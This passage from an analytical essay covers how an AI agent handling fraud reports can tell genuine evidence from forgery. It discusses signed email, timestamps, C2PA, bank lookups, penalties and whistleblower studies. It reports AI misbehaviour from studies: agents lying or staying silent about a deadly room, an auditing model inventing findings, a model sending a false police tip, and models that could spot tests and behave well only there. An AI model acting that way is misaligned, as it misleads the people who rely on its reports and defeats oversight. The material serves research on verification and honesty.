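Suspicion also has drawbacks, as two 2026 experiments with AI agents show. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) had language models play applicants, insurance claimants and used-car sellers, while other models judged their claims. Each model making claims knew 12 or 24 facts. Half of these could be checked, but the judging model's budget covered only a few checks.

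The researchers tested the effect of checking on one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When claims were free and the receiver couldn't check them, the sender invented and exaggerated far more, and the receiver became more suspicious of true claims and judged the facts less accurately. When the receiver could see the truth behind every claim, fabrication largely disappeared, but the sender left out more unfavorable facts. A better detector could likewise push a dishonest reporter from forgery to omission. For example, a rival could send real records showing a payment to the finance chief but leave out the board minutes that approved it.

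The researchers also measured "paranoia", the share of facts, weighted by importance, on which a receiver rejected a true claim. GPT-5 mini had the highest paranoia, at 0.22, yet was one of the two best receivers. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest but finished last because it spent so much on checks. Moderate suspicion evidently did little harm in this game, where the penalty for misjudging one fact was small, but ignoring a real fraud could do much more.

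Doubt was more closely linked to harm in *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026). Four AI agents had to choose among four rooms, three with food and a deadly one that cost a point. One agent knew which room was deadly, and the others didn't know that anyone knew. The informed agent behaved honestly in 79 of 392 runs, and 237 agents received its warnings. Many doubted them aloud, including 84% of the agents running on Claude Opus 5. Of the agents that voiced doubt, 44% entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that didn't.

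This is a correlation, and agents that argued may have differed in other ways. The researchers ruled out one explanation, that agents doubted the warning because someone had already assigned them the deadly room. Only 15 agents were in that position, and they voiced doubt less often than the rest. Agents had some reason to doubt the warning, since informed agents behaved deceptively in 73% of all runs, mostly by proposing the deadly room to others or by keeping quiet. But informed agents very rarely made outright false statements, so a specific warning deserved more trust than their general conduct suggested.

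When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew the answer, the share of honest runs in which anyone else entered the deadly room fell from 88% to 0.4%. The warnings were no easier to verify, but the agents now had reason to think that a warning could come from someone who knew the answer. The accounts agent might similarly judge a report better if it knew which employees could see the payments. Telling the four agents also led to more lies, since informed agents falsely denied knowing the answer in 39 runs.

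### Do consistency and detail still cost a forger more?

The work of keeping forged documents consistent grows quickly as more are added. Ten documents form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and 20 form 190. Forgers also used to struggle with detail. Pawlick and colleagues cite earlier research showing that fake online reviews tended to lack concrete details, such as where things were.

A forger can use a language model to write such descriptions and to check a dossier for contradictions before sending it. Real records also contain typing errors and missing pages, so an agent that demanded perfect consistency would flag honest reporters. If the agent instead treated perfect consistency as suspicious, forgers would learn to add mistakes.

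Detail may still persuade AI agents more than it should. In another part of *Four Bridges*, Casey and colleagues made one model honest in two ways. One version wrote longer warnings, and 4% of the agents that received them voiced doubt, compared with 37% of those that received the other version's one-line warnings. The warnings may have differed in more than length, but if length made the difference, a forger could gain the same trust with almost no extra effort by writing longer warnings.

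The agent also has difficulty checking long dossiers. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, a 2026 study of AI document audits, a model searched large batches of documents for planted text. It found only 4 of 144 items, and also reported items it had invented, in fluent, well-organized tables. An agent that worked this way would have a low β and a high α. It would probably do better with a few documents at a time, though it could then miss contradictions between batches.

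Details are most useful when the agent can check them, because each specific claim gives a forger another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each detail in a forged dossier has a 20% chance of failing a check, independently of the others, and the agent flags any dossier with a failure. Nine details would be enough to deter human-written forgeries, and 19 would be enough to deter machine-written ones. But if each genuine detail also has a 2% chance of failing, because of a typing error or a lost file, the agent would flag 17% of genuine dossiers with nine details and 32% of those with 19.

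If AI help cut the forger's failure rate from 20% to 5% per detail, the agent would need 80 details to deter machine-written forgeries, and would then flag about 80% of genuine dossiers. More detail can solve that problem only if the agent can check it against something the forger doesn't control, such as a bank's own records.

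## Records a forger cannot easily make

Ordinary business leaves records that nobody made to persuade anyone. When the finance chief emails a supplier, the company's mail server usually signs the message, and when money leaves the company's account, the bank records the transfer. An honest reporter can pass on such records at almost no cost, while a forger might have to steal a key or bribe a bank employee to fake one. Hard evidence is evidence that a forger can't produce, or can produce only at much greater cost than an honest reporter. In the running example, hard evidence has to cost the honest reporter at most 10 and the forger at least 6.

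### Documents, screenshots and metadata

A plain narrative fails this test, since either sender can write one for 0.1. Screenshots and copies of invoices used to do somewhat better because a forger had to imitate the layout and typefaces. Image generators can now do this, and the AI models that Tan and colleagues tested failed to detect most of the best imitations.

Forged paperwork could fool professionals long before AI. Russell Wasendorf, who owned the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, embezzled millions of dollars from customers and hid the theft with false bank statements. He wrote in a signed statement, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, that the forgeries had begun nearly 20 years earlier.

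Digital files also carry metadata, such as the date of creation and the program that made the file, and computers keep logs of who opened or changed it. Computers make these records automatically, so an honest reporter does no extra work to produce them. But *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, warns that anyone can easily edit unsigned metadata. A forger can also set a computer's clock back before writing a file. Logs are better evidence if the forger lacks permission to change them, but a system administrator often has it.

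Craig Wright, an Australian with a background in computer security, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. In *COPA v Wright Judgment*, Mellor (2024), the judge in the London case, found that Wright had forged documents "on a grand scale" and that most of the forgeries were clumsy. One paper, supposedly from 2008, mentioned a software function that another programmer introduced in 2014 and used the name "Bitcoin Core", which also dates from 2014. To avoid such mistakes, a forger has to remember everything that did not yet exist on the document's supposed date.

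The claimant, the Crypto Open Patent Alliance, says in its *Schedule of Dr Wright's Further Forged Documents* (2024) that Wright produced new documents after its expert had examined his first ones, and that all but one of the new documents were in formats with little or no metadata. An agent that checks metadata will therefore catch careless forgers, but others can avoid the check by sending a plain text file. The agent also can't treat missing metadata as proof of forgery, because an honest reporter may have only a printout.

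Mellor thought the real Satoshi could have settled the matter easily, for example by moving some of the earliest bitcoins. Moving them requires a secret key that only their owner should have. A transfer would take the owner almost no effort but would be practically impossible for an impostor, so a single one would have been stronger evidence than all of Wright's documents.

### How a digital signature works

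Bitcoin transfers, signed email and signed photographs all rely on a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may know.

1. Software reduces the message to a hash, a number that changes unpredictably if even one character of the message changes.
2. The signer uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. The recipient uses the public key to turn the signature back into a hash, and compares it with the hash of the message that arrived.

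A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the message is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a forger alters the message so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails.

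The forger needs the private key to sign the altered message. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the method is secure only as long as nobody can factor them.

A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed the message and that it hasn't changed since, but the message can still be false. A bookkeeper's signature on an invoice can be valid even if nobody did the work. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes the same limit for recordings: verification can't establish "that the scene itself is true" or reveal events that nobody recorded.

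Sometimes the agent only needs to know who a record came from. Sending an email that orders a false invoice is part of the fraud, so proof that the finance chief sent it is strong evidence. Knowing the source also helps a lot when the signer has no reason to lie, as when a bank signs a statement of its customer's payments.

### Signed email

Most honest reporters have never signed anything with a private key, but their email provider has probably done it for them. Under the DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) standard, the sender's mail server signs the content and most of the headers of each outgoing message. The recipient's server then checks the signature using a public key it fetches from the internet's directory of domain names.

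Engineers designed DKIM to stop spammers from impersonating other senders. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Ok Google* (2020) that it also had an unplanned effect, because its signatures stay in people's mailboxes and can authenticate a message years later. WikiLeaks, ProPublica and the Associated Press have used them to verify leaked emails. An employee who received an incriminating email already has this proof, and an outsider would have to break into an account or obtain the server's key to fake it.

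Insiders can forge signed email much more easily, and their main deterrent is the risk of getting caught. The signature identifies the mail server but not who was at the keyboard, so a rival who finds the finance chief's computer unlocked can send a validly signed confession. Someone who runs the company's mail server could sign messages in any employee's name.

Outsiders have occasionally succeeded too. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris showed that Google's signing keys were short enough to crack within hours on rented computers, and he forged messages from the company's founders. Google then switched to longer keys. Slavin's *Phishers exploit Google Sites DKIM replay to steal login credentials* reports that attackers got Google to sign their text in April 2025. They put a phishing message in the name of an app, and Google included that name in an automatic security alert with a valid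 signature.

An honest reporter can also lose this proof. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* notes that forwarding an email strips out the headers needed for the check, so the employee must have kept the original. Old signatures could also become worthless if Google does what Green wants, which is to retire its keys regularly and publish the old private ones so that thieves can no longer prove that stolen emails are real. In *DKIM*, diziet (2023) announced a tool that does this automatically for people who run their own mail servers. Once a private key is public, anybody can forge messages from the period when it was in use, so an employee who comes forward late can't use the signature as proof either.

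Bloomberg News (2025) examined thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein but could strongly authenticate only some of them. Many of the older messages dated from before signing was common, as the reporters explained in a passage quoted in *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025). For these, they relied partly on the quantity of material, arguing that consistent metadata and content covering two decades would be difficult to fabricate. That argument helps an employee with an entire mailbox much more than one with three emails.

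### Timestamps

A trusted timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain date. The reporter sends the document's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the document. The procedure costs almost nothing for both honest reporters and forgers.

A timestamp can help separate genuine records from forged ones because nobody can obtain one for a date in the past. Suppose an accounts clerk notes each suspicious payment as it happens and has every note timestamped. A rival who decides in October to invent a fraud that began in March can't get timestamps from March, though a rival who started planning in March could. A patient forger could also timestamp twenty different stories and later reveal only the one that fits events, so a timestamp is most persuasive when the document contains details that nobody could have guessed at the time.

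Timestamps can also preserve a signed email's value as evidence. An employee who has an email timestamped on arrival can show later that it existed before the private key became public. Green discusses timestamping as an objection to his plan and accepts that it would work, but thinks few thieves are in a position to do it. A worried employee who receives the emails could do it easily.

### Recordings signed at capture

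Some cameras sign photographs as they take them, using the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The camera attaches a hash of the image and a manifest, which is a signed record of where the image came from and how it was edited. This takes no extra effort or expense for an honest reporter who owns such a camera and keeps the original file. But *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that a screenshot can remove the manifest. The standard also covers text only in formats such as PDF and Office files, so the plain text of a report can't carry a manifest.

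A forger has to get a false image signed, and this has proved easier than it sounds. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) describes how Adam Horshack made a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image. In November 2025, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, which checking tools use to establish that its signing key can be trusted. Months later, one approved tool still marked the signature valid, another marked it invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

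Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed image and changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, without the checking tools detecting either change. In an accusation, the time and place can matter more than the picture. A photograph of the finance chief having lunch with a supplier proves little unless the agent knows when and where it was taken. The researchers conclude that nobody should rely on the standard yet for legal evidence or financial disclosures.

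Young and colleagues are more hopeful about the standard, which Microsoft helped to found. Of the 60 combinations of results that manifests and two other kinds of check could produce, they found that 20 give high confidence that a file and its attached claims are unchanged. That confidence depends on signing in a well-protected data center. Phones can come fairly close to that level of protection, but the owner of an ordinary PC can usually alter any program on it, including the one that signs.

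Even with better security, a forger can print a false invoice and photograph it with a properly working camera, producing a validly signed photograph of a forged invoice. Legitimate signers can also attach false claims. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid manifest can label an AI-generated image as human-made.

The same technology can make real evidence look fake. In an attack that Young and colleagues describe, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The tool truthfully records that it changed the image, and a careless checker then labels the whole photograph as AI-generated. A guilty finance chief could use this to discredit an honest reporter. The signaling game has no player who tries to discredit real evidence, since its forgers always want the agent to intervene.

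### Records that the agent looks up itself

The agent can ask the bank instead of judging a copy of a bank statement. An honest reporter then only has to name the account and the date. A forger has to change the bank's records, create a real transaction or intercept the agent's question. The bank's answer is the sort of harder second signal that Vaccari's model of job applications relies on, because AI help with writing does little to make it easier to produce.

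Auditors normally confirm a client's balance by sending the bank a form for an officer to sign and return. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013) found that Peregrine's auditor had let the company's own staff prepare the form and supply the address. The address was a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He forged a bank employee's signature on the form and returned it to the auditor. The company's accounts for 2011 overstated its funds by more than $215 million.

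The fraud came to light in 2012, after the industry's self-regulator, the National Futures Association, pressed Wasendorf to allow electronic confirmation of the balances. Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud* reports that he had resisted such a service. Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012) gives a similar account, but both articles draw on the company that runs the service, which had an interest in taking credit. Electronic confirmation left Wasendorf no reply to forge, whereas he had defeated the paper check with only a post office box and a pen.

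An outside source helps only if it is hard for a forger to add to or change, which rules out much of the web. A writer quoted on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, under *Entries Tagged "trust"*, spent 20 minutes putting an article full of lies on a personal website to show how easy it is to mislead AI systems. An agent that searched the web for the finance chief's name might find an accusation the rival posted the day before.

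Even an accurate bank record shows only that money moved. A rival with authority over payments could send company money to the finance chief's account, report the transfer and let the bank confirm it. If the rival used personal funds, the forgery would cost the full amount of the transfer, and the rival would have nothing to gain from a payment worth 6 or more. A rival who uses company money mainly risks the bank's records also showing who approved the payment.

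### Who has access to good records

The cost of forging most of these records depends heavily on who the forger is. Forging a signed email might cost a stranger far more than 6 but cost the person who runs the mail server almost nothing. The agent therefore needs to know how many forgers have that kind of access and how many honest reporters hold such a record.

Suppose 70% of honest reporters have an original signed email that supports their case, and 10% of forgers can produce a false one. Everyone who can attach such an email does. With a prior of 0.5, the probability that a dossier with a signed email is genuine is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05), or about 0.88. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the agent should act. If 20% of forgers can produce one, the probability falls to 0.78, just below the threshold. In a small company where half the staff know the administrator's password, a signed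 email would be weak evidence.

This hurts the other 30% of honest reporters, who cannot attach signed email. Once the agent expects it, a dossier without it has only a 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25 probability of being genuine. In a trusted office with a prior of 0.9, the agent would act on a plain dossier if nobody could attach signed email. If people can attach it, in the same shares as before, the probability that a plain dossier is genuine falls to 0.75, and the agent ignores it.

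People who see wrongdoing by chance are likely to lack records that are hard to forge. A warehouse worker might have one photograph of a half-empty lorry, taken on an old phone, or only a clear memory of what the driver said. Young and colleagues expect that as signed media spread, people may grow more skeptical of everything else, and they worry about citizens who film human rights abuses without signing tools. An agent could reduce this harm by using a weak report to decide where to look. The worker's memory proves little, but it may include a date and a registration number, which the agent can compare with the haulage company's records.

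Genuine records can also mislead by omission. Every email in a dossier may have a valid signature, but the one that explains a payment may have been left out. Bloomberg News found evidence that somebody had deleted some of the Epstein emails, and nobody could learn what those emails said from the signatures on the rest. Selective disclosure is easier than forgery because every page is real. The agent's best defense is to choose which records it sees, for example by requesting all the payments on an account for a year instead of the three that the person making the report picked out.

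The table compares the costs, assuming that the honest reporter has access to the record in question.

| Evidence | Cost to an honest reporter | Cost to a forger | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain narrative | Minutes of writing | The same | A false account reads like a true one |
| Copies and screenshots | Minutes | Minutes, with an image generator | Appearance no longer shows origin |
| Metadata and logs | Nothing | Low for anyone who can edit them | Altered clocks; formats without metadata |
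| Signed email (DKIM) | Nothing, with the original message | High for outsiders, low for whoever controls the account or server | Borrowed accounts; published keys; forwarded copies |
| Trusted timestamp | Almost nothing, if obtained at the time | Almost nothing with planning; backdating is practically impossible | Shows when a document existed, even if it is false |
| Recording signed at capture (C2PA) | Nothing extra, with a suitable camera | A camera and a staged scene | Revoked certificates; changed times and places |
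| Third party's record, looked up by the agent | Naming the account and date | High, unless the forger controls the route or makes a real payment | Diverted questions; real payments with a false explanation |

### When the forger supplies the outside check

Peregrine's auditor wrote to what she thought was the bank, but the person under suspicion controlled where the letter went, so her verification failed. An AI agent is more vulnerable to this because everything it perceives arrives through software. When it asks a bank about a payment, a program sends the question and returns the answer, and whoever controls that program can fake the answer.

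The protection this check gives depends on the forger's position. A stranger who can only email the agent cannot influence the bank's reply. A colleague who can edit the company's list of contacts might be able to redirect the question, as Wasendorf did. The person who operates the agent can invent everything, including the bank, the reply and the regulator's telephone number. In Anthropic's simulated tests, for example, an AI investigator makes up both the tools and their results.

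Signatures do not solve the problem, because the agent normally needs a tool to check them and the operator can make that tool report success. Young and colleagues warn that a malicious person who controls a computer can alter the output of a correctly working checking program. In *Being honest with AIs*, published by Redwood Research, Lukas Finnveden says he knows of no way for a language model to verify a private key without outside tools. In principle, a model could do the arithmetic in its written reasoning, but checking a typical 2048-bit RSA signature takes about 17 multiplications of 617-digit numbers, and a single error would make the result wrong. The model would also have to know the bank's real public key, and a forger who supplies the model's files could include a false one.

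Suppose a check always confirms a genuine case and always exposes a forger who doesn't control it, but also confirms the staged case of any forger who does. If c is the share of forgers with that control, then

posterior after confirmation = prior / (prior + (1 − prior) × c)

With a prior of 0.5, the agent can act on a confirmed case only if c is at most 0.25. If nine out of ten staged cases are simulations in which the evaluator writes the bank's replies, the probability that a confirmed case is genuine is only 0.53. Asking three banks instead of one would not help, because the same evaluator would answer for all three.

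A record therefore separates genuine cases from staged ones only if it can be checked through something the forger doesn't control. This is realistic against the rival in the accounts department, who probably can't tamper with the connection to the bank. It is unrealistic against an evaluator, although acting on a staged case inside a sealed test harms nobody. The most dangerous arrangement combines invented evidence with a working connection to the outside world. If someone placed an agent in a fictitious company but left its email switched on, the agent's accusation would reach a real regulator. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police while performing example tasks, which shows that such connections can be live when nobody intends them to be.

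Developers can stop more forgers from tampering with the check. They could run the bank lookup on their own servers, so that the company using the agent can't rewrite the replies. Phones can already produce a signed report of whether a program is running unmodified, and a similar report could cover the agent's tools. Letting the agent browse freely might also help, since a forger would have to invent a page for every search the agent tried. Finnveden notes that a determined attacker could do this by pausing the AI after each query, though it might be harder than preparing evidence in advance. Another AI system could now write those pages, which makes this easier. All of these measures require the agent to trust the developer, who trains the model and can run it in any environment.

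### Proposals for honest messages from developers

Finnveden proposes a way for developers to make themselves believable to their own models when offering them deals. A company might want to offer a possibly misaligned AI system something in return for revealing its goals, but a system that has been through thousands of invented scenarios would have good reason to doubt the offer. Applying the proposal to evidence of wrongdoing extends it beyond deals, and the support for that extension is argument.

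The company chooses a string, the "honesty string", and publicly promises never to lie to a model when the string is present. It then filters the string out of everything that customers send. Models learn about the promise from their training data. The string doesn't have to be secret, because the filter stops outsiders from using it. Outsiders could still try to persuade a model that some other string has the same meaning, so the company would also train its models to trust only the real one.

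Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this idea into rules for an imaginary company. The company places one tag before and one after each statement it vouches for. Only designated administrators may use the tags, and the security team blocks them and similar strings in everyone else's input. The company logs every known use. A compliance officer reviews the log each quarter and publishes a report, and employees may expose violations without retaliation. False statements may appear between the tags only in the text used for a model's initial training and in tests of models that have learned not to rely on the tags. Forethought calls the draft a rough research note.

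In the signaling game, the tags cost an authorized administrator almost nothing, while an outside forger has to defeat the filter or corrupt an administrator, which could easily cost more than 6. The protection is weaker where a model runs outside the developer's control, because nobody can then enforce the filter. The draft would train such models to know this.

A developer could rarely vouch for a dossier about another company's finance chief. The draft forbids only deliberate lies, so an administrator fooled by the rival could put a false accusation between the tags without breaking the rules. The developer can better vouch for the agent's surroundings, for example by stating that the bank lookup in this session reaches a real bank. Finnveden also suggests giving outside users the string if they agree to audits of what they tell the model. A company's compliance office could use this arrangement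 to pass on reports it had already checked.

But if a developer tagged every real session, models could recognize tests by the missing tag and behave well only in those. Forethought avoids this by reserving the tags for rare occasions and stating that their absence is not significant evidence of deception. Most real dossiers would therefore have no tag, and the agent could judge them no better than before.

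Neither proposal prevents the developer from lying. The developer controls the filter, the administrators and the model's training, so it could put a false statement between the tags. Forethought acknowledges that a model can't easily check even the tag against a published hash, because the developer could fake the checking tool's result. The draft adds that no law prevents people from defrauding AI systems.

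Reputation is the main restraint on the developer. Finnveden expects companies to keep public promises partly because breaking them would be embarrassing. This embarrassment is a lying cost of the kind Kartik models, and it deters the developer only if the expected damage is greater than the benefit of the lie. If exposure would do 100 units of damage to a company and had a 5% chance of happening, the expected damage would be 5, too little to deter a lie worth 6. The logs, the quarterly reports and the protection for employees who speak out all make exposure more likely. Finnveden also proposes that companies compensate AI systems harmed by trusting a lie, which would make a successful deception less profitable.

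A model also has to learn about the reputation from training data that the developer selects. Both proposals rely on the hope that years of public discussion would be hard to fake. The Bloomberg reporters made the same argument about two decades of email, and that argument weakens as AI systems get better at producing large amounts of consistent text. Forethought's draft would have the company promise not to remove evidence of its violations from the training data, but the model would have to trust that promise too.

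The tags are least useful when the developer is the one accused. In one scenario from Lynch and colleagues, an AI system finds that a fictional Anthropic is about to publish a false safety result. The company under suspicion employs the people who can mark a message as honest. An employee with real evidence would need an administrator's permission to use the tags, while managers who wanted to explain the evidence away could use them at once.

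## Penalties for false reports and the cost of giving a name

An honest reporter who has no signed email or bank record can still agree to pay a penalty for lying. Agreeing takes a few seconds whether or not the accusation is true, but only a liar expects to pay. A penalty can therefore separate genuine cases from staged ones even when making the report takes almost no money or effort.

### How large the penalty has to be

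Suppose a forger sends the accounts agent a machine-written dossier, which costs 0.1, to obtain an intervention worth 6. Investigators later expose a share q of forgers, and each of those pays a penalty F. The forger's expected cost is 0.1 + qF, so forgers stay out when

F ≥ (BF − 0.1) / q

If q is 0.3, seven forgers in ten escape, so the penalty has to be at least 5.9 / 0.3, or about 20, which is more than three times the forger's prize. If investigators exposed forgeries before the agent acted, caught forgers would also lose the prize, and a penalty of about 14 would be enough.

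Investigators also sometimes punish honest reporters by mistake. If this happens to 2% of them, a penalty of 20 reduces an honest reporter's payoff by 0.4 on average and leaves a net gain of 9.5. The same penalty reduces a forger's payoff by 6 on average. The table shows what happens as forgers become harder to catch, with wrongful punishment still at 2%.

| Chance of catching a forger | Penalty needed | Honest reporter's expected penalty | Honest reporter's net gain |
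|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 19.7 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 59 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| 3% | 197 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 590 | 11.8 | −1.9 |

The averages make the lower rows look better than they are. A penalty of 197 is almost twenty times what the honest reporter stands to gain, and many people would refuse even a 2% risk of it. It would also be hard to collect, and if a forger has only 10 to lose, investigators have to catch 59% of forgers, however large the official penalty is.

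If every wrong accusation led to a penalty, an employee who honestly mistook a consulting fee for embezzlement would be as likely to be punished as a forger. Perjury laws avoid this by punishing only people who knew their statement was false. But knowledge is hard to prove, so this protection for honest mistakes also lowers the chance of convicting forgers.

### Lawsuits that cost more when they fail

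The False Claims Act, a US law, lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit. Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction* (2014), compared such suits with the tip program that the Dodd-Frank Act created at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Both pay for information that leads to a successful case. A tip to the SEC can be anonymous and costs almost nothing, while a lawsuit is expensive, especially for someone who loses.

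The model separates strong evidence from weak evidence, but it assumes that the government can easily spot outright fabrications, so extending it to forgers takes some argument. The important similarity is that a forger, like an employee with weak evidence, expects to do badly if somebody investigates.

In the paper's example, 100 of the government's 1,000 suppliers could each gain $6 million by committing fraud, and a supplier who gets caught pays $20 million. The government can afford 50 investigations. An employee with strong evidence is sure to win, while one who has only heard a rumor wins one time in ten. Reporting costs either employee $250,000, mostly in damage to their career.

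Paying whistleblowers more can lead to more fraud. A reward of 10% of the $20 million is worth $2 million to the employee with strong evidence but only $200,000 on average to the one with a rumor, who therefore keeps quiet. At 25%, the rumor is worth $500,000 on average, so everybody reports and the government can't tell good tips from bad. If it received 100 accurate tips and 400 inaccurate ones, its 50 investigations would uncover about 10 frauds. A fraudulent supplier would then run a 10% risk of losing $20 million, too little to deter a fraud worth $6 million. (The paper puts the risk at 20%, which would also be too low.)

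A cost that falls only on those who lose can again separate employees with strong evidence from those with only a rumor. If a failed case cost the employee another $500,000, a rumor would be worth pursuing only for a reward above 35%. An employee with strong evidence never loses in this example and so would never bear the extra cost. With a 25% reward, only that employee would pursue a case.

Real qui tam suits have costs of this kind. The whistleblower pays lawyers to develop the case while the Department of Justice decides whether to join. If it joins, the government pays the remaining costs. Otherwise, the whistleblower has to drop the case or keep paying, and a court can make the loser pay the winner's costs. According to figures that Casey and Niblett cite, the government's side won or settled 95% of the cases the department had joined by September 2009, and 6% of the others. The department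 may simply be better at winning, and the figures can't show how many weak claims the costs deterred people from filing.

An accounts agent with a public email address faces a problem like the SEC's. Even before Dodd-Frank, the SEC received far more complaints than it could examine, and it failed to act on nine years of warnings from the analyst Harry Markopolos about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Casey and Niblett also predicted that Facebook's bounty for software bugs would attract too many reports because reporting was free, and something similar later happened to curl.

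### Balancing rewards, penalties and proof

Fabricated claims are the main subject of a model by Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*. An employee knows whether the firm has broken the law and can file a claim either way. If the court convicts the firm, the employee receives a reward R. If it acquits, the employee pays a penalty f. Let n be the chance that the court acquits a guilty firm, and p the chance that it convicts an innocent one. A true claim is worth filing when

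(1 − n) / n > f / R

and a false claim is worth filing when

p / (1 − p) > f / R

Suppose the court decides one case in five wrongly, whether the firm is guilty or innocent. The odds of success are then four to one for a true claim and one to four for a false one, so employees file only true claims if the penalty is between a quarter of the reward and four times the reward. A penalty equal to the reward works whenever the court is right more than half the time. If both are 10, a true claim is worth 6 on average and a false one −6.

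Retaliation upsets this balance. If the employee loses 7 to retaliation by the firm, a true claim is worth −1 and nobody reports anything. Buccirossi and colleagues show that the reward should then exceed the penalty by twice the loss from retaliation. With a reward of 24 and a penalty of 10, a true claim is worth 10.2 and a false one is worth −10.2.

The court's standard of proof has to fit the reward and the penalty. If the penalty is twice the reward, and a stricter court acquits 45% of guilty firms in order to convict only 5% of innocent ones, honest employees would stop reporting. A court that is too easily convinced could make false claims profitable. Only greater accuracy, which reduces both errors, helps in every case. The paper concludes that reward programs are unsuitable for countries with unreliable courts. By the same reasoning, an AI agent shouldn't rely on penalties at a company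 whose investigators often get the facts wrong.

### A laboratory test of whistleblower protection

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested how people respond when reporting brings a benefit. They recruited 600 people, nearly all students, at the University of Hamburg and divided them among six versions of a game. In each of 30 rounds, a group consisted of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, and the bystander lost 70 if nobody discovered the violation. The employee saw what the employer did and could make a true or false report. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to pay for an investigation. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing.

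Half the employees were less productive than their likely replacements, so their employers had good reason to dismiss them. If reporting protected them from dismissal, these employees would benefit from making a false report. The table gives the results for the four main versions.

| | No protection | Any report protects | Report protects if the prosecutor investigates | Report protects if the investigation confirms misconduct |
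|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Less productive employees who reported falsely | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
| More productive employees who reported falsely | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

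Protecting everyone who reported led to more true reports and many more false ones. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% without protection to 58% with it. Prosecutors investigated fewer of the reports, and employers did not misbehave any less. When only confirmed reports brought protection, false reports became rare again and true ones stayed common.

The experiment had no penalties, so it shows only what happens when lying stops being profitable. Its false reporters also differ from the rival in the accounts department, because they wanted to keep their jobs and gained nothing from harming the employer. Such people could send false accusations to an AI agent if doing so counted as a protected report. They would benefit from the report itself, as evaluators do, but unlike evaluators they would have jobs and reputations to lose.

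Conscience did little to deter false reports. In another version, the employer lost 10 points in every investigation, so a false report could harm an innocent person. The share of false reports hardly changed, at 72% for less productive employees and 31% for the others. At least among people like these, the lying costs in Kartik's model would therefore have to come mainly from punishment.

Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend protecting only people whose reports are confirmed. In real life, confirmation can take years, and investigators may reach the wrong conclusion. They cite a German geriatric nurse who correctly reported her employer and lost her job. Several German courts upheld the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights sided with her.

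### Are named reports more reliable?

Punishing someone for a false report normally requires knowing their name, so named reports ought to be true more often than anonymous ones. Data from company hotlines fit this prediction. NAVEX's *Workplace Whistleblowing* draws on 1.86 million reports made in 2023 through the reporting systems the company sells. Investigators substantiated 50% of named reports and 33% of anonymous ones. Turteltaub quotes earlier rates of 47% and 36% from NAVEX's 2016 report.

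Fear of a penalty is only one possible explanation for the difference between named and anonymous reports. Investigators can question a named reporter, but NAVEX puts the follow-up rate for anonymous reports at only 27%. A true anonymous report may go unproven because the reporter never received the question that mattered.

Some investigators are also less likely to pursue anonymous reports. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research on members of corporate audit committees, who oversee a company's accounts. The members found anonymous allegations less credible and often chose not to investigate them, even when the alleged threat to the company's financial reports was very serious. They devoted significant resources to identical allegations from named sources.

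The accounts agent could reasonably treat a name as weak evidence in a report's favor. But even the 50% rate for named reports is well below the agent's threshold of 0.8, and most hotline reports concern everyday conduct at work rather than fraud. If the agent ignored anonymous reports, it would also miss many true ones. An article on the law firm Littler's website cites NAVEX data showing that about 52% of reports in the United States were anonymous, and links the high rate to fear of retaliation.

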